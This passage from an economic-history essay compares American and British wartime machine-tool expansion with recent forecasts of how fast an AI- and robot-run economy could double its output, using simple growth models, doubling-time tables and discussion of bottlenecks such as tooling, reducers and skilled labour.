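Output per machine in American metalworking nearly tripled during the war. This is the best wartime evidence for this view, since AI might find the same kinds of improvement sooner. Supporters could also object that the formula treats making as a fixed block of time, when a sufficiently capable AI would design better robots and faster processes. That objection is reasonable over several years but less convincing over the first 18 months, because somebody has to build the robots and prove the processes before they save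 any time.

Others hold that physical steps will take up most of the lead time. Converting an American car-engine plant to aircraft engines took about 23 months because it required special machinery. Steel still needs time to heat and cool, and a die still needs trials. But many of those 23 months were probably spent in queues at the tool builders. Better forecasts, earlier orders and fuller use of existing machines could have shortened the queues without speeding up the physical steps.

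Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think AI will be transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations can change. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. In the newer essay, all three argue that finding a bottleneck should be the start of the analysis. In medicine, for instance, the next question is whether clinical trials could be made faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing on computers.

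With tooling, too, an army could test the riskiest step of a new process before it buys the factory, require suppliers to share data on their machines, and approve standard equipment straight away while it checks the rest. AI could do much of the checking, but officials would have to change the rules for its results to count.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap in AI's performance between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. Writing a machining program is a fairly good example of the first kind, since software can compare the simulated part with the design. Deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar supplier during a war is much more open-ended, and at Mesquite that decision took far more time than any machining program could have saved.

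Mesquite supports their emphasis on organisations, but it doesn't show that organisations will always be the main limit. A well-run programme in 1941 could still wait months for a gear grinder. If AI cut planning time to almost nothing and governments learned to approve projects quickly, the wait for machines would make up a larger share of the lead time.

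## How fast machine tools can be used to make more machine tools

American machine-tool output doubled about once a year between 1939 and 1941. The number of machine tools in American metalworking factories grew much more slowly, by about 61 per cent in the five years from the start of 1940. This difference matters for AI forecasts because several of them expect the whole stock of factories and machines to double in about a year.

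### Keeping machines back to make more

A tool builder can sell a new lathe to an engine factory or keep it to make parts for more machine tools. Keeping it raises later output, but the engine factory has to wait.

Suppose tool builders have 1,000 machines, make two new machines a year for each one they have, and can always find workers. If they sell everything, arms plants get 2,000 machines a year. If they keep 1,000 of the first year's machines for themselves, they can make 4,000 a year once those are running.

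| Total delivered to arms plants | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders sell everything | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Builders keep 1,000, running from the start of year 2 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Builders keep 1,000, running from the start of year 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |

Without a delay, the arms plants catch up after 18 months, but if the new machines take an extra year to start work, catching up takes 30 months. In the summer of 1940, when Britain feared an invasion, a plan that left its arms plants short of machines until the end of 1941 would have been hard to defend.

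Both governments favoured tool builders to some extent. According to the Office of Price Administration's *New Machine Tools* (1942), American builders were the first industry to receive a priority rating, and theirs was one of the highest. The British state rented machines to builders under more than 300 schemes, and Hornby reports that it spent almost half the money for them in 1940, early enough to help with the 1942 peak. But the rented machines equalled only about 1.4 per cent of wartime British output, so the schemes put relatively few machine tools to work making more.

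### How fast American output doubled

If output grows by a factor of F in m months, its doubling time is m × ln 2 / ln F. Time put American machine tool deliveries at $200 million in 1939 and $840 million in 1941, which gives a doubling time of 11.6 months. The trade association's lower figure for 1941, $775 million, gives 12.3 months.

Higher prices account for some of this growth. In May 1941 the government asked builders to hold their prices, but the Office of Price Administration found that many had raised them anyway and that the official index missed part of the increase. The Office didn't say how large the increase was. The doubling time becomes 13.2 months if prices rose by 10 per cent over the two years, and 14.2 months if they rose by 20 per cent.

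Measuring output by the number of machines avoids the problem of prices. Output rose from 34,000 machines in 1938 to 307,000 in 1942, doubling about every 15 months. Starting from a slump year makes the growth look faster, and the average machine may have changed in size or complexity.

Growth also slowed each year.

| Period | Output, $ million | Growth | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
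| 1939–40 | 200 to 450 | 2.25-fold | 10.3 months |
| 1940–41 | 450 to 775 | 1.72-fold | 15.3 months |
| 1941–42 | 775 to about 1,300 | 1.68-fold | 16.1 months |

Growth in machine tool deliveries slowed more sharply than the annual totals show. Builders were already delivering $100 million of machines a month when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and they averaged only about $108 million a month in 1942, even though they had more orders than they could fill.

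### Growth that builders could not repeat

Most of the growth up to 1941 came from a 2.6-fold rise in employment and from using existing plant more intensively. Builders could add hours on existing machines only until those machines ran around the clock. Machines averaged 1.3 shifts a day in May 1941, so going to three would have multiplied machine-hours by 2.3.

Rebuilding old machines and pooling idle shops also raised output without waiting for new machines, but the supply of both was limited. *1941* describes rebuilders fitting new spindles, bearings, gears and motors to machines 20 to 40 years old. One firm lengthened a lathe from 20 feet to 100 by adding four sections to its bed, so that it could turn ships' propeller shafts. In York, Pennsylvania, machine shops pooled their capacity and took on contracts that none could have handled alone.

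Tool builders ran short of experienced workers to train recruits long before they would have run out of people to hire. Five million Americans were unemployed at the end of 1941, and the tool builders would have had to double their workforce of 110,000 more than five times to hire them all.

### A simple model of the loop

Let K be the value of the tools that tool builders have in use. Suppose that each year they set aside new tools worth r times K for themselves, and that each new tool starts producing after a delay of L years. The tools that start work today are then the ones that builders set aside L years ago, when K was smaller:

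dK/dt = r·K(t − L)

If K grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL) at that earlier date, so

g = r·e^(−gL)

The doubling time is ln 2 / g. With r = 1 and a delay of one year, g is 0.567, since e^(−0.567) is also 0.567. The model leaves out wear and assumes that there are always enough workers, metal and power.

| r, per year | One-year delay | Six-month delay | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|
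| 0.5 | 23.6 months | 20.4 | 16.6 |
| 1 | 14.7 | 11.8 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

When r is 1, halving the delay from a year to six months shortens the doubling time by about a fifth, while doubling r shortens it by a third. Shorter lead times help, but the doubling time falls by a smaller proportion than the lead time because builders still have to make enough tools to double the stock.

In the previous section's example, instant thinking cut an 18-month lead time to 10.8 months. With r = 1, that would reduce the doubling time from 17.2 months to 14.1. Over three years, the stock of machine tools would grow 5.9-fold instead of 4.3-fold.

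Running machines longer raises r, because each one makes more in a year. Going from 1.3 shifts to three would raise r from 1 to 2.3 and cut the doubling time from 14.7 months to 9.1, even if the delay stayed at a year. So robots that could staff a night shift might speed up the loop more than software that halved the lead time.

The value of r in wartime is unknown, but r = 1 was probably possible for the tool builders alone. The industry's total investment was about $240 million in 1952, less than a fifth of its 1942 output. That figure probably understates the plant's replacement cost, and it leaves out subcontractors. But even three times that amount would have been only a little over half of the builders' 1942 output. They would, however, have struggled to staff the extra machines.

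For American industry as a whole, r was much lower. The 307,000 machines built in 1942 equaled roughly a quarter of those in use. At that rate, the stock would have taken 2.7 years to double, even if every new machine had stayed in the country, no machines had worn out, and there had been no delay. At the stock's actual average growth rate from 1940 to 1945, doubling would have taken about seven years.

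### Forecasts for an economy of AI and robots

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimate of how fast an automated economy could grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026) uses American government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. Binder uses these to calculate which mix of industries could expand together fastest if they reinvested all their output. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s, and American military planners later used them to study how fast industry could mobilise for another war.

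Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job, that a robot body costs $30,000, and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. After allowing for delays and more expensive mining, Binder finds that the economy would double in 1.2 years if factories ran at emergency levels, or in nine months if they never stopped. If people consumed part of the output, the 1.2 years could rise to about 2.2.

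Binder treats delays in the same way as the formula above. He adds that a factory under construction for six months ties up its materials for only about three months on average, because the last ones arrive just before it opens. By that reasoning, a machine tool that takes a year to build has an effective delay of about six months, plus the time to install it.

Binder allows an average of only one month to transport, install and commission equipment. That looks short for machine tools, though they are a small part of all equipment. The treatment of tooling is also weak, because the tables describe an ordinary year. If factories redesigned most of their products for robots to make, they would need new dies and fixtures all at once.

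Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries for such rapid growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder starts from current American industry and keeps consumption at its present level. Machinery output doubles within months because the industry is small compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity takes 2.4 years to double at emergency levels of use, or about four years with realistic delays. The next doubling is much faster.

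The war partly supports the idea that a small machinery industry can grow quickly when it has priority. But American tool builders had priority and still took about a year to double their output, even with idle capacity to draw on. To double within months, the industry would need robots to remove the labour shortage, and new machines would have to start work almost immediately.

Machine tools may not be what limits industrial growth in the long run. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* compares industries by how long their equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything their suppliers use. With current technology, energy production is the slowest. The tool builders' large output relative to their investment is consistent with this, though that comparison leaves out the steelworks and power stations that supplied them.

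Binder describes several estimates as consistent with a doubling time of about a year. They include Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and Will MacAskill, describes three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build robots by themselves, and later machines manufacture with atomic precision. It also discusses the case for doubling times of a week. The war can be a guide only to the first stage.

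In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), superintelligent AI runs special economic zones in the United States and China. In one of its two endings, most new factories in the zones make equipment for more factories, and the zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The zones would double in size in about a year if they had to supply themselves, but they grow faster because they can buy from the rest of the economy.

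*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), by Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI, is more cautious. It assumes that human managers stay in charge and leaves out the possibility of robots building robots. It uses past surges in production, most of them from the Second World War, to estimate how a sudden rise in demand would affect robot production.

| Forecast | What doubles | Doubling time |
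|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* | All output of an automated economy, with everything reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* | Electricity output, starting from today's industry | About 4 years, then faster |
| *AI 2027* | The robot economy | About a year or less |
| Denain and Rivière | Annual production of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots | 10 to 16 months |

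Denain and Rivière's figure is the closest to the wartime record, because it measures annual production of one kind of product. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the war, doubling about every eight months. Machine-tool output never grew that fast. Aircraft makers could expand so quickly because they were filling factories with tools that others had built. So a surge in production of finished weapons, or of robots, does not show how fast industry can reproduce its own equipment.

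### Converting car factories

*AI 2027* compares its robot boom to wartime conversion. The AI company in the story buys a tenth of America's car factories and expects to make about 100,000 robots a month, or one for each car those factories used to build. That ratio is reasonable for final assembly. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory could make about 0.09 humanoid robots per square foot a year, compared with 0.1 cars. Their robot estimate is based on one manufacturer's discounted target.

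In the scenario, conversion is about five times faster than it was in the war. Converting an American car-engine plant to aircraft engines took about 23 months to reach full production, so it would take about 4.6 months in the scenario. A modern American car plant can change over its assembly lines in six to ten months, according to Denain and Rivière, which makes 4.6 months seem less extreme. But changing an assembly line is easier than equipping a factory to machine a new engine, which was the slow part of conversion in 1942.

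*AI 2027* justifies the speed with a scenario in which AI guides each worker by phone and tracks every supplier's progress. It also cites, with great caution, a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time. Better coordination would certainly have helped in 1941. But unlike the builders of a data centre, who install finished computers, the people equipping a factory may have to wait for machines that nobody has made yet.

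How long a car maker waits for new machine tools when it changes products depends on how many of its old machines it can reuse. During the war, car makers could reuse most of their machines for some tank engines but few for aero-engines. Robot assembly resembles car assembly, so much of the conveyor and handling equipment could probably stay, but the robots' joints are harder to make.

Most of those joints need a precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. Building a million humanoids a month would take 24 times as many reducers. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase in output is plausible in about three years if demand surged. *AI 2027* forecasts a million robots a month in less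 than a year, though its total includes vehicles and factory equipment that may need fewer reducers.

A country can also convert its existing factories only once. After a car factory has switched to making robots, further growth has to come from new plant. Binder finds that reusing existing buildings and equipment would bring forward the doubling of electricity output by a few months at most, because most are already in use or are things like houses. Wartime conversion is therefore better evidence that a country could make a first batch of robots quickly than that its economy could keep doubling.

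*AI 2027* also argues that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Its figures suggest that Tesla's Shanghai factory weighs at most about 600,000 tons and makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year. But the factory buys its steel and machinery from others, so a fair comparison would also include the weight of the steelworks and tool builders. Binder's tables include these suppliers and still give a doubling time of about a year, so they are a much better reason to take that figure seriously.

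### Machine types, chips, metals and skilled labour

Binder's method can miss the kind of bottleneck that mattered most in 1941, a shortage of a particular type of machine. The tables measure each industry in dollars, so a surplus of ordinary lathes can appear to make up for a shortage of gear grinders, even though a factory could not substitute one for the other.

One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* raised a similar objection about computer chips, arguing that the need to double production of advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle to rapid growth. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment needed, and that producers could make up for long lead times by expanding more. But he acknowledged that a larger industry in the tables could contain a hidden bottleneck. Another commenter suggested that it might be hard to make many more of the most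 advanced chipmaking machines, but much easier to make more of the older kinds of chip. This would resemble the war, when standard machine tools became plentiful while specialised ones were still scarce.

Cheap robot labour could ease some of these shortages, because several simpler machines can replace some automatics if there are enough operators. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* similarly argues that an automated economy could grow faster by using more labour-intensive methods and cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Such methods would not help where only one type of machine can finish a gear or thread accurately.

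Raw materials are a weaker objection. Binder estimates that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even much more expensive ore would slow growth only slightly. Cheap oil, however, would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Britain's wartime metal shortages were partly shortages of rolling mills and presses, which a growing economy can build after some delay.

Skilled labour is a more serious problem if automation is incomplete. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do that one. Tool builders could not have reassigned workers this way in 1941. If the remaining task had been scraping lathe beds, a released machinist would have needed years of practice, and output could have grown only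 as fast as builders trained fitters. Binder's main estimate avoids this problem by assuming that AI can do the scraping too.

Many people doubt that growth would be nearly this fast. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes sceptics who expect factory construction times, regulation and limits on AI research itself to spread the change over decades. The war shows that governments can remove some of these obstacles quickly, but the United States still took until 1943 to finish much of the plant it had ordered in 1941.

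Another commenter asked who would buy so much output. Others suggested that countries or companies might keep building to compete with one another, as in an arms race. The American machine-tool boom depended on the government as that kind of customer, and orders collapsed once it had the factories it wanted.
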